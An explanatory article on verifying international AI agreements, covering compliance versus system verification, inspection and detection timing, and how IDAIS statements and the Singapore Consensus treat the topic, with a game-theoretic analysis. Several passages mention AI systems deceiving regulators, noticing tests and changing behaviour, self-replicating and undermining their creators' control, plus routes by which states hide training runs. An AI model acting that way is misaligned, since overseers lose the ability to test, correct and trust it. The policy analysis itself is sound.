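# Verification of AI agreements as a research priority in international scientific statements

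## What it means to verify an AI agreement

Verification of AI agreements means checking whether governments and companies keep the promises they make about artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists from China and the West have called for it since 2023, mostly through the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), meetings at which leading researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, sign a common statement. The call also appears throughout the Singapore Consensus, a longer report on safety research that more than 100 people from universities, companies and government institutes discussed in 2025 and updated in 2026. The IDAIS statements and the Singapore Consensus are nonbinding texts that experts from several countries agreed on and published together. Most of the agreements the signatories hope to see verified are still only proposals.

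### The AI terms

Developers make a modern AI model through a training run, in which a learning program processes an enormous amount of text, images and other data. For the largest models, a run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the amount of calculation in the run, and engineers count it in operations, each a single calculation on two numbers. A rough estimate of compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on far fewer chips than training requires.

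Some of the harm that worries the signatories would come from people using a model to design a weapon or break into computer networks, and some would come from the systems themselves. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers mostly judge this by behaviour because, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges, scientists still largely do not understand what goals, if any, today's systems have. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. People might bring this about passively, by handing over one decision after another, or the systems might actively work against the controls.

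A red line is a capability or behaviour that no AI system should be allowed to have, such as the ability to copy itself without human approval. The World Economic Forum (2025) applies the term both to harmful uses by people and to harmful actions systems take on their own. Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and spend less on safety because each fears falling behind. A company or country may recognise a danger and still continue, because it would lose its position if it stopped alone, and the danger would barely shrink.

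### Two meanings of one word

The glossary of the 2025 Singapore Consensus defines verification as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification", where a specification is a precise account of how the system should behave. It summarizes verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?", meaning whether the specification was worth meeting. Both terms come from systems engineering, and neither definition mentions a treaty or a rival.

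People who write about treaties define verification in different ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, defines it as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, counts any process by which the member states of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) treats verification as an everyday idea, putting checks on a nuclear-armed enemy in the same family as checking that a child has brushed its teeth.

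Compliance verification establishes whether a state or company has kept a commitment it made, while system verification establishes whether an AI system meets its specification. The two can give different results. A company that promises not to train any model above a certain amount of compute could keep that promise and still produce a small model that lies to its users, in violation of its specification. It could also secretly exceed the limit and produce a model that fully meets its specification.

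An engineer who verifies her own company's system has full access to it and good reason to want the truth, so her main difficulty is the system's complexity. An inspector who verifies compliance with an agreement deals with an organisation that may be hiding something, and has to rely on what it lets him see and what he can learn without its help. The engineer has less of an advantage if the system can mislead her.

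The documents use "verification" in more than one sense. The glossary of the 2025 Singapore Consensus defines it only in the engineering sense, but a later passage on functions built into chips refers to "verifying compliance, even for international agreements". The new edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeps the glossary entry and uses the treaty sense more often. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board mixes the two in a single definition. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the board takes AI verification to cover how developers train their systems, what the systems can do, and whether anyone tested them properly for safety, which combines facts about the systems with facts about what people did. At a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025), Anja Kaspersen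 of the engineering association IEEE complained that technical and policy people often use the same terms with different meanings. So a call for "verification research" may be a call for better engineering, better inspection, or both, and readers have to tell which from the context.

### Who checks whom

Compliance verification involves at least two parties, which Baker and colleagues call by terms from computer security. The Prover tries to show, perhaps falsely, that it has kept the rules, and the Verifier tries to find out whether it has.

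In the simplest arrangement, a state checks a developer on its own soil. The scientists who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) in Venice want governments to be able to check a company's test results and whether it has put in place the precautions described in its safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. This is ordinary regulation, so the state can use the law to demand records, send in inspectors and punish a refusal. Many of the treaty verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would serve domestic regulators equally well.

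When one state checks another, the Verifier has no common law to rely on. The state being checked is responsible for the companies on its territory as well as its own laboratories and armed forces. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite photography and espionage, which need no permission, from cooperative ones, in which the Prover takes an active part. They expect unilateral methods to reveal little about what a computer is calculating, since a satellite can find a data centre but cannot detect which program is running inside it. Under many agreements, each state would be both Prover and Verifier, showing its own compliance while checking its rival's. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing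 toward systems far beyond human ability, and the text supports each country's independent efforts to verify compliance.

An outside body can check both. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes as the UN's nuclear watchdog, responsible for making sure that nobody diverts nuclear technology to military purposes. The equivalent in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is a "verification authority" that employs inspectors. The choice of verifier affects both the politics and the security of the arrangement. Governments do not trust each other to police themselves, so they have to weigh their need for "justified confidence in compliance" against the risk of letting outsiders near their secrets.

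These arrangements depend on one another. A government that cannot see what its own developers are doing cannot give a rival reliable information, even if it is honest. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, therefore proposes that governments register large training runs at home and that an international audit then examine whether each country's rules meet a common standard. The international body would check the regulators, who would check the companies. This chain also helps assign blame for violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its territory before a foreign Verifier does. If it reports the company, suspicion falls on the company, but if it stays silent, suspicion falls on the government too.

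### From rule to response

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms that check compliance. Tracing a single commitment gives a finer breakdown, in which a working regime needs a measurable rule, a declaration, monitoring, inspection, a judgement and a response.

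Most of the goals that lead governments to negotiate AI agreements, such as preventing harmful capabilities, cannot be measured directly. Someone has to translate them into statements about a model, its data or its code, for example that developers used fewer than a given number of operations to train it, or that it scores below a given mark on a test. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state can follow the technical rule while the danger that prompted it remains, so showing that the rule serves its purpose takes a separate analysis. They recommend cautious thresholds where precise ones are impossible, and regular review.

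Next, the parties declare what they have and what they do. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the owners of large clusters of AI chips report the clusters, and the users report what they ran on them, including the training code and the weights. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, which exempts universities and small firms. The users' reports contain a company's most valuable secrets, so the scheme depends on technology that lets a Verifier confirm a claim without taking the material behind it. Reports of ownership are less sensitive, and the United States and the Soviet Union made similar ones when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

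A declaration gives the Verifier claims to check against other evidence. Baker and colleagues list four ways this can fail. The Prover may describe a computation falsely, truthfully declare one that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run an undeclared computation on a cluster the Verifier knows about, or own a cluster the Verifier doesn't know about. A rational cheat picks the route least likely to be detected, so the chance of catching him is roughly the lowest of the four detection rates, not the average. If a regime exposed false reports 95 per cent of the time but found hidden data centres only 30 per cent of the time, it would catch a rational cheat about 30 per cent of the time, and money spent on detecting more false reports would be wasted. This estimate leaves out a cheat who spreads small violations over several routes.

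Monitoring is routine observation between declarations, through satellite images, power consumption, devices attached to or built into chips that report on their use, and staff who can safely blow the whistle. Inspection sends people to the sites themselves. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey include challenge inspections, in which the Verifier asks for access to a site it chooses, as well as inspectors stationed permanently at known sites. In nuclear non-proliferation, the other parties may presume that a state that blocks inspectors is hiding a violation, and Baker and colleagues would let an AI agreement treat the refusal as a breach in itself.

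The evidence will seldom be conclusive, so a person or committee has to decide how much confidence is enough. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent as a level a Verifier might accept. For doubtful findings, they lay out a series of responses, each of which uses up more goodwill than the one before: asking for an explanation, investigating the particular point, demanding more intrusive checks there, demanding that a cluster pause, and imposing a partial penalty.

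Responding to violations is separate from verification and is often the job of a different institution. The IAEA establishes whether a state has complied and mostly refers apparent violations to other states, chiefly through the UN Security Council. For AI, possible responses range from matching the other side's non-compliance, to sanctions and export controls, to cyberattacks or bombing. Ideally, the threat of a response is enough to deter violations. Hardware can combine verification and enforcement, because a chip that blocks a prohibited job does both. This is convenient, but it gives whoever controls the blocking a great deal of power, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

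### Detection in time

A violation that comes to light too late might as well have stayed hidden. Baker and colleagues link verification to "timely and effective enforcement", and what counts as timely depends on what the cheater stands to gain. Detection has to come before he has a decisive lead, with enough time left over for the others to do something about it. Write *d* for the time from the start of the violation to its discovery, *j* for the time the parties need to reach a judgement, *r* for the time before their response takes effect, and *T* for the time the cheater needs to build a lead that the others cannot undo. The regime does its job only if

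*d* + *j* + *r* < *T*.

Suppose a secret training run takes 120 days and the finished model would give its developer a decisive advantage. If governments spend 30 days arguing over the evidence and their response takes another 30 to have an effect, inspectors have fewer than 60 days to find the run. With one visit a year, they could easily arrive months after it ended. Monthly visits would leave some spare time, but not much if the first clue is ambiguous and the parties escalate one step at a time.

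AI makes this inequality harder to satisfy in several ways. Inspectors can still count a missile a year after it is built, but a trained model is a file that its owner keeps even if the data centre closes. The best opportunity for detection is therefore during training, when thousands of chips are running and drawing power. Running a finished model at scale also takes many chips, which gives inspectors another chance, but Baker and colleagues admit it is unclear whether a leading model has to run at scale to be dangerous.

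The Verifier's task also gets harder over time. As chips become faster and more plentiful and algorithms become more efficient, a violation that takes a vast installation today will need a smaller one later. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They propose a more modest goal of monitoring the most advanced systems so that others can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Harack and colleagues start from the pessimistic assumptions that algorithms will progress rapidly and that developers can spread training runs over many sites with little loss of efficiency.

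Nobody knows how large a lead, in time, would be decisive. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, which the 2026 Singapore Consensus treats as a real possibility, a few months might be enough. If rivals can catch up quickly by imitation, a cheater might gain little lasting advantage, and the regime could be slower. The inequality is the same in both cases, but people who disagree about *T* will disagree about whether a proposed regime is good enough, even when they agree on every detail of its monitoring.

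### Three rules

A cap on training compute is the clearest case of compliance verification alone. If no developer may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the parties can declare their clusters and training runs, and a checker can compare them with the cap without examining how the resulting models behave. The difficulty is finding undeclared chips, and it depends on the level of the cap. At the speeds in the earlier example, breaking a cap of 10²⁶ operations within 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, while breaking a cap of 10²⁴ takes about 320, which would fit in a modest server room. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the threshold falls, smaller facilities become harder to tell from ordinary buildings and the number of buildings to consider grows. They also find that the search for hidden capacity fails before the other parts of enforcement do. Even if everyone verifiably respects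 the cap, the models trained under it may still be unsafe.

Verifying a promise to run a given safety test means checking the company's conduct, even though the test itself examines a system. The Verifier wants to know whether the company ran the agreed test on the model it is actually releasing, under the agreed conditions, and reported the real result. A company can keep this promise even if its model fails badly, and it can break the promise with a safe model by testing an older version or skipping half of the questions. Hardware that signs a record of what it has run could settle some of these points. Baker and colleagues insist on treating the quality of the test as a separate problem. Even with perfect tests, there might be no confidential way to run them, or no knowledge of the hidden models that most need testing, and proof that a company ran a test does not show that the test is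 any good.

The ban on systems that deceive their regulators needs both kinds of verification. The Beijing signatories of IDAIS want no AI system to be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross their other red lines, which include weapons development and self-replication. To check a state's compliance, a Verifier must first know that it has seen all the relevant models, which is the old problem of incomplete declarations and hidden clusters. It must then establish that each model lacks the ability to deceive in this way, and even a fully cooperative Prover may be unable to help with that. Singapore AISI reports that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that some models now notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model with the ability to deceive its regulators could also make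 the tests give wrong results.

Such a system would fool its developers first. They would examine it, find nothing, and tell their government so in good faith. The government would then pass a false assurance to its rival, although nobody had lied. Sanctions make little sense against a state in that position. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces a different response from scientists at the 2023 IDAIS meeting in Oxford, who proposed that if a system crosses a red line, its operators must immediately shut it down, including all copies. Whether they have shut down every copy is again a question of compliance, which is hard to check because the copies are files and easy to hide.

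## What each consensus document says about verification

Neither the first IDAIS statement, from October 2023, nor the second contains the word "verification". They call for governments to register AI models, auditors to examine companies, and developers to prove that their systems are safe. These measures assume that someone can check compliance, but the statements do not ask anyone to work out how. The signatories first made that request at their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024. Since then, one text has included it in a single sentence, another has left it out, and a third has restored it as a priority.

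### Registration and audits, 2023–2024

Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting. Tsinghua AIR, the institute for AI industry research that Zhang founded, reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe met on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Only some of them signed the resulting statement. CHAI, the centre Russell founded at Berkeley, released it on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The IDAIS website lists 19 signatories, including Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Hinton first signed a statement at the second meeting.

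The IDAIS (2023) statement is about 450 words long, and nearly everything in it that involves checking is in one paragraph on domestic regulation. Governments would register the creation, sale and use of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, to gain what the signatories call "critical and currently missing visibility" into new risks. They would also monitor large data centres, track incidents, and require the developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits of their safety and information security. Developers would share their risk assessments and their predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. They would have to satisfy regulators before deployment that a system would not cross a red line, and for the most advanced models they would have to do so during training as well.

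All of these checks are made by governments on companies in their own countries. On relations between states, the Oxford signatories ask governments to "rein in reckless competition" and to create an international coordination process, but they don't suggest how one government could tell whether another was doing its part. Registering models and monitoring data centres would produce much of the information a foreign inspector would want, but the signatories don't propose sharing it for that purpose.

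The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, drew a different mix of people. The 24 signatories include Hinton, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Nobody signed on behalf of an American AI company. The participants wrote the statement after a day of discussion and presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI. FAR.AI housed the organisers at the time, so this is the hosts' own account.

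Most of the Beijing statement concerns five red lines, which forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking undue power, helping build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceiving people about any of this. The statement extends the Oxford statement's registration from models to training runs, with a threshold set in compute or capability. It also adds the first check on states in any of the texts, an international audit of each country's rules against global standards, and makes access to global markets depend on the result.

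The IDAIS statement proposes audits of "domestic regulations". Under a literal reading, a country with sound rules on paper could pass while a developer on its territory ignored them, unless the auditors also looked at enforcement. The signatories do not say who the auditors would be, what they could see or how a country might appeal. They want multilateral institutions with "enforcement mechanisms" but describe none apart from the loss of market access.

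The Beijing statement calls for research on testing AI systems, including automated evaluation and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers would carry the burden of proof and could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Like the Oxford statement, the Beijing statement asks companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but it reserves none of that money for methods of checking states or companies that might be hiding something.

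### Verification gets its own funds

According to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the participants came to Venice to find ways of enforcing the Beijing red lines. They met on 5–8 September 2024 in a building owned by their co-host, the Berggruen Institute. The first day's sessions covered early-warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, international governance and verification. The statement came out of those sessions, and on the second day the scientists presented it to a group of policymakers that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels introduced the statement to readers of the institute's magazine by recalling the manifesto with which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1955.

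The signatories recommend three processes. The first is a set of agreements and institutions for emergencies, and the second is a framework under which developers must make a safety case before deploying a model above a given capability. The third, "Independent Global AI Safety and Verification Research", is meant to produce techniques for checking whether safety claims by developers, "and potentially other states", are true. This third process covers safety research in general as well as verification. The passage on it takes up a little over 200 of the statement's roughly 1,200 words, but "verify" and related words appear 15 times in the whole text and not at all in the first two statements.

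IDAIS says the methods should be "privacy-preserving and secure" and describes their use growing in stages. At first they "would" let a state check a developer's test results and precautions. In the future they "may also" let states check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs and compliance with the safety framework. Eventually, comprehensive verification "could" combine independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The wording becomes more tentative at each step, and the signatories give no dates. They evidently saw checking companies as the nearer task and thought the same tools might later be used between governments.

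The Venice statement proposes paying for the work through a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. It gives no figure, whereas the two earlier statements specify one third. Under the earlier proposals, companies would have spent much of the money on their own safety work, while the Venice funds would support independent researchers. In one passage, this independence depends on money from many governments and philanthropists, but another lists corporations among those who should make the research possible, so it is unclear whether a company may help pay for the instruments that will be used on it.

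Verification also appears in the other two pillars. An international body that brings together national safety authorities could, "over time", set standards for verification methods and commit to using them to enforce the safety framework within each country, again with market access as the reward. Outside auditors would need enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. While a model runs, automated checks would verify that the assumptions in its safety case still hold, and would shut the model down if it were operating outside its intended environment. The signatories use the same word for the audits, which are compliance verification, and the automated checks, which are system verification.

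The last sentence of the Venice statement justifies the whole programme on the grounds that trusted verification methods "have allowed, and could allow again", states to commit to specific agreements despite geopolitical tension. The signatories do not name the agreements they have in mind. Their argument goes beyond catching states that break an agreement, since it holds that verification makes agreements possible. No other IDAIS text published so far makes this argument so directly.

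The IDAIS site lists 31 signatories of the Venice statement, while FAR.AI's page marks 33, adding Ya-Qin Zhang and Berkeley's Dawn Song. Zhang took part in the meeting, so the shorter list may be incomplete. Both lists include Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic; Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI; and Ong Chen Hui, an official at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Four staff members of the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, also signed. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, although people who work at them sign its statements.

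### One sentence in Singapore, an adjective in Shanghai

Singapore's government brought together a broader group in 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives, and that leaders came from 11 countries (counting the European Union as one). The resulting report, the Singapore Consensus, appeared on 8 May 2025 and groups research proposals under three headings: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they exist. Tegmark, who contributed to it, told Euronews that the AI summit in Paris earlier that year had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety. Unlike the IDAIS texts, the report has contributors rather than signatories, and a list of research topics commits them to much less than a call for international rules would.

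The Singapore Consensus mentions cross-border compliance in one sentence, which says that functions built into chips could help with verifying compliance "even for international agreements". The word "even" places treaties at the far end of the range of uses, and elsewhere the document mostly uses "verification" in its engineering sense. Verifying international agreements, one of the Venice statement's three pillars, is only an example in the Singapore Consensus.

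The fourth IDAIS meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* (2025), the meeting's statement calls for safety assurance from developers, commitments to "global verifiable behavioral red lines", and investment in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement. FAR.AI's summary adds that an international body should support the red lines by coordinating standards and verification.

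The Shanghai formula requires the red lines themselves to be verifiable, so a line that nobody can check would not qualify. By that standard, some of the Beijing lines need rewriting. Inspectors and developers would disagree about how to apply "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power", starting with the meaning of "unduly". A ban on cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses is easier to apply, at least after an attack, because investigators can trace it and estimate the damage. The Shanghai formula therefore requires drafting that the scientists had not yet done in 2024, when the Beijing signatories listed "methods and techniques to operationalize these red lines" as future work.

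The Shanghai statement also changes what needs to be verified. The Venice signatories wanted to check what developers and states claim. The Shanghai red lines concern what an AI system does, whoever owns it, and the evidence behind them is that some existing systems already have, in the signatories' words, "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI points out that earlier IDAIS statements placed such risks largely in the future. An international body would presumably still have to check whether states apply the red lines. The statement's three calls do not include a fund for verification methods, and the research that the signatories single out for investment is on safe design.

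The Shanghai list has 32 names and reaches further into Chinese institutions than the earlier ones. It is the first to include staff of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Wei Kai and Hu Naying. The academy is a state-affiliated research body that writes AI standards and tests models. Other signatories include Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the US-based Center for AI Safety and advises the developer xAI. After the meeting, the scientists presented the text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, as they had in Beijing. The statement does not bind the Chinese government, but people close to China's testing system have signed a text that includes the phrase "verifiable red lines".

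The phrase spread beyond IDAIS within weeks. In September 2025, shortly before the annual high-level week of the UN General Assembly, CHAI and two other organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose supporters include politicians, writers and Nobel laureates as well as AI researchers. The call says an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" is necessary to prevent "universally unacceptable risks", and that it should hold all providers of advanced AI accountable to shared thresholds. It urges governments to conclude the agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The call is only a few paragraphs long and mentions verification only in the word "verifiable", without specifying who would verify compliance or how.

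The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute in October 2025, does not mention verification. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and both had signed the call for verification research in Venice a year earlier. A prohibition would achieve little if states could not tell whether others were complying. However, the omission is weak evidence about what the signatories think of verification, because the statement is only one sentence long and was meant to gather as many signatures as possible.

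### Three texts from 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is a useful comparison because it has the widest official backing of any document in the group. The countries at the 2023 British summit commissioned the series. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, while more than 100 independent experts had full control over the content. Bengio chairs it, and Hinton, Yao, Russell and Zhang all contributed. The report sets out scientific evidence for policymakers and makes no specific recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The absence of a call for verification research is therefore not evidence for or against the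 view that verification is a priority.

The fifth IDAIS statement's omission of verification is more telling. The statement came out of a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang all signed it, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), published by Tsinghua IIIS, which Yao heads. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in both languages. The statement's roughly 1,500 words are instead about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. The signatories expect such people to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year.

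The London text uses words related to "verify" three times. Two refer to checking a user's identity before giving them access to a dangerous model. The third refers to formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, which the signatories recommend for hardening computer systems. They do not ask for a way to check whether a state has kept an agreement, or repeat the Venice proposal for funds or the Shanghai proposal for an international verification body.

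The signatories do, however, propose measures that someone would have to verify. They say governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and a delay in wider availability, and should write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They consider delays especially important for models with openly published weights, because a developer cannot take such a release back. They assign a special responsibility for coordination to the United States and China. If a developer in either country published a model that should have been held back, the other country would want to know whether the tests had taken place, but the statement offers only mechanisms for sharing information about threats.

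The London statement recommends that the leading AI countries each build "domestic capacity" to test the most advanced models for cyberattack and biological abilities, so that developers are not the only judges of their own products. The Chinese version uses *zizhu*, which is closer to "self-directed" and puts slightly more weight on each country's independence. Domestic testing resembles the approach of the 2023 Oxford statement, in which governments check companies rather than one another. The shift away from verification is more surprising because the organisers knew the subject: the co-host was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director, Robert Trager, had helped to lead a long report on verifying international agreements the year before. They had chosen a threat that states share, and the statement gives no reason for leaving verification out.

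The second conference took place in Singapore on 18–19 May 2026, and the updated report, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), followed in July. Its front matter lists people from Huawei, the Japan AI Safety Institute and several Chinese and Singaporean universities. The report's stated aim is to attract public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with capabilities. The executive summary sets this aim against a rise of more than 400 per cent in a year in revenue from the most advanced models. The new edition arranges research priorities by policy area to help officials decide what to fund. Hardware-enabled proof that a party has kept its commitments is among the few research directions that appear in every area.

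That is much more than the one sentence it got in 2025. The new edition also emphasizes hardware, which was only one of the three routes the Venice signatories listed, alongside audits and software. Section 2.3 still uses "verification" in the engineering sense, so counting the word in the two editions would overstate how much attention treaties get. The new edition recommends research but does not say that any government should accept the resulting checks.

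### How far "repeatedly" holds

Whether scientists have repeatedly asked for AI agreements to be verifiable depends on how strictly one defines a request. All five IDAIS statements include some outside check on developers, if London's government-run testing counts. Six of the ten documents mentioned here refer to checks that reach beyond a single country: the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and both editions of the Singapore Consensus. However, the check in the Beijing statement is an audit of national rules, and the *Global Call* refers to checks in a single word. Only the Venice statement and the 2026 Singapore Consensus explicitly prioritize research into methods of checking commitments, though one sentence in the 2025 edition is a weaker example.

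The call for verification research peaked in Venice, shifted towards the behaviour of AI systems in Shanghai, and was missing in London, a month before the Singapore meeting whose report gave it new prominence. The Oxford text includes only registration, auditing and the monitoring of data centres, so it is wrong to read the Venice programme into it and say that scientists have called for verification research since 2023.

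The documents are also only partly independent of one another, because several people took part in more than one. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five IDAIS statements. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, Russell's centre helped to launch the *Global Call*, and Tegmark signed in Oxford and Shanghai and contributed to the first Singapore Consensus. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, directs the Singapore institute that published the 2026 edition. Pan Xudong of Fudan University is on the lists for both Shanghai and the 2026 edition. When a proposal reappears in these documents, it shows that a well-connected group has kept raising it at several governments' events and in front of Chinese officials. This is much weaker evidence that the proposal is right than ten separate panels each arriving at it would be.

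The statements also give different reasons for verification. Only the Venice statement argues that it would let rival states make agreements they could not otherwise make. The Oxford statement cites governments' inability to see what companies were doing, and the Shanghai statement cites AI systems deceiving the people who build them.

| Document | Date | What to verify | Who verifies | Stated reason |
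|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford | October 2023 | Developers' safety, security and respect for red lines | Domestic regulators, independent auditors | Governments lack sight of new risks |
| IDAIS, Beijing | March 2024 | Developers' respect for red lines; whether national rules meet global standards | Domestic regulators; an international audit | To stop the development and use of systems that cross red lines |
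| IDAIS, Venice | September 2024 | Developers' test results and precautions; later, other states' claims and declared training runs | States and independent auditors; later, other states | Trusted methods let states commit to agreements despite tension |
| Singapore Consensus | May 2025 | Compliance, "even" with international agreements, through hardware | Parties to the agreement | Part of a research agenda for preventing danger from AI |
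| IDAIS, Shanghai | July 2025 | Whether AI systems stay within behavioural red lines | Developers, with an international body coordinating | Systems already deceive people and may escape control |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | Whether AI providers respect shared red lines | Nobody named | To prevent universally unacceptable risks |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2025 | Nothing named | Nobody named | None given for verification |
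| *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026 | No recommendations | No recommendations | To inform policymakers |
| IDAIS, London | April 2026 | Models' cyber and biological abilities, but no agreement between states | Each country's own evaluators | Non-state attackers are gaining the abilities of states |
| Singapore Consensus | July 2026 | Whether parties keep their commitments, through hardware | Those who rely on the commitments | Safety research must keep pace with capabilities |

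## Why rival states want proof that the other side complies

Restraint is rational, as Wagman puts it in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The Venice signatories relied on the same reasoning when they claimed that verification lets rival states make agreements. It has three premises and a conclusion:

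1. Each side would rather that both held back than that both raced.
2. Each side fears being the only one to hold back.
3. Neither side can easily see whether the other is cheating.
4. So neither will hold back without proof that the other is doing the same.

Rival states prefer joint restraint because a system that escapes control in one country could do harm in every other. But each fears that a rival who races alone might gain a lead that nobody can undo. Satellites cannot show what a rival's data centres are computing, so two governments that both sincerely want restraint could still end up racing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, expects verification to let countries pursue shared commitments "with greater confidence that others are upholding them".

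### Temptation and fear

A state might break an agreement because it benefits from cheating, or only because it expects the other side to cheat. Verification works differently in these two situations, as the two simple games in the table show. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for the state concerned.

| Outcome for a state | Cheating is tempting | Joint restraint is best |
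|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It cheats and the rival restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains and the rival cheats | 0 | 0 |

Now let *d* be the probability that a state catches its rival's cheating early enough to respond. If it does, both sides race and each gets 1.

In the game where cheating is tempting, a state that restrains itself gets 3 if its rival does too. If it cheats while the rival restrains itself, it gets 1 if caught, which happens with probability *d*, and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4 − 3*d*. Restraint is the better choice when 3 is greater than 4 − 3*d*, or when *d* exceeds 1/3. Verification can therefore be far from perfect and still deter cheating, but the regime imagined earlier, which would catch a rational cheat only about 30 per cent of the time, falls just below this threshold.

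The threshold depends on how much a lead is worth. If being the only state to cheat were worth 10 instead of 4, a state would restrain itself only if *d* exceeded 7/9, or about 78 per cent. People who think the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest should therefore demand much better verification than people who expect rivals to catch up. False alarms also raise the threshold. With the payoff for cheating back at 4, if inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10 per cent of the time and the accusation sets off a race, restraint is worth only 2.8 on average and *d* has to exceed 0.4.

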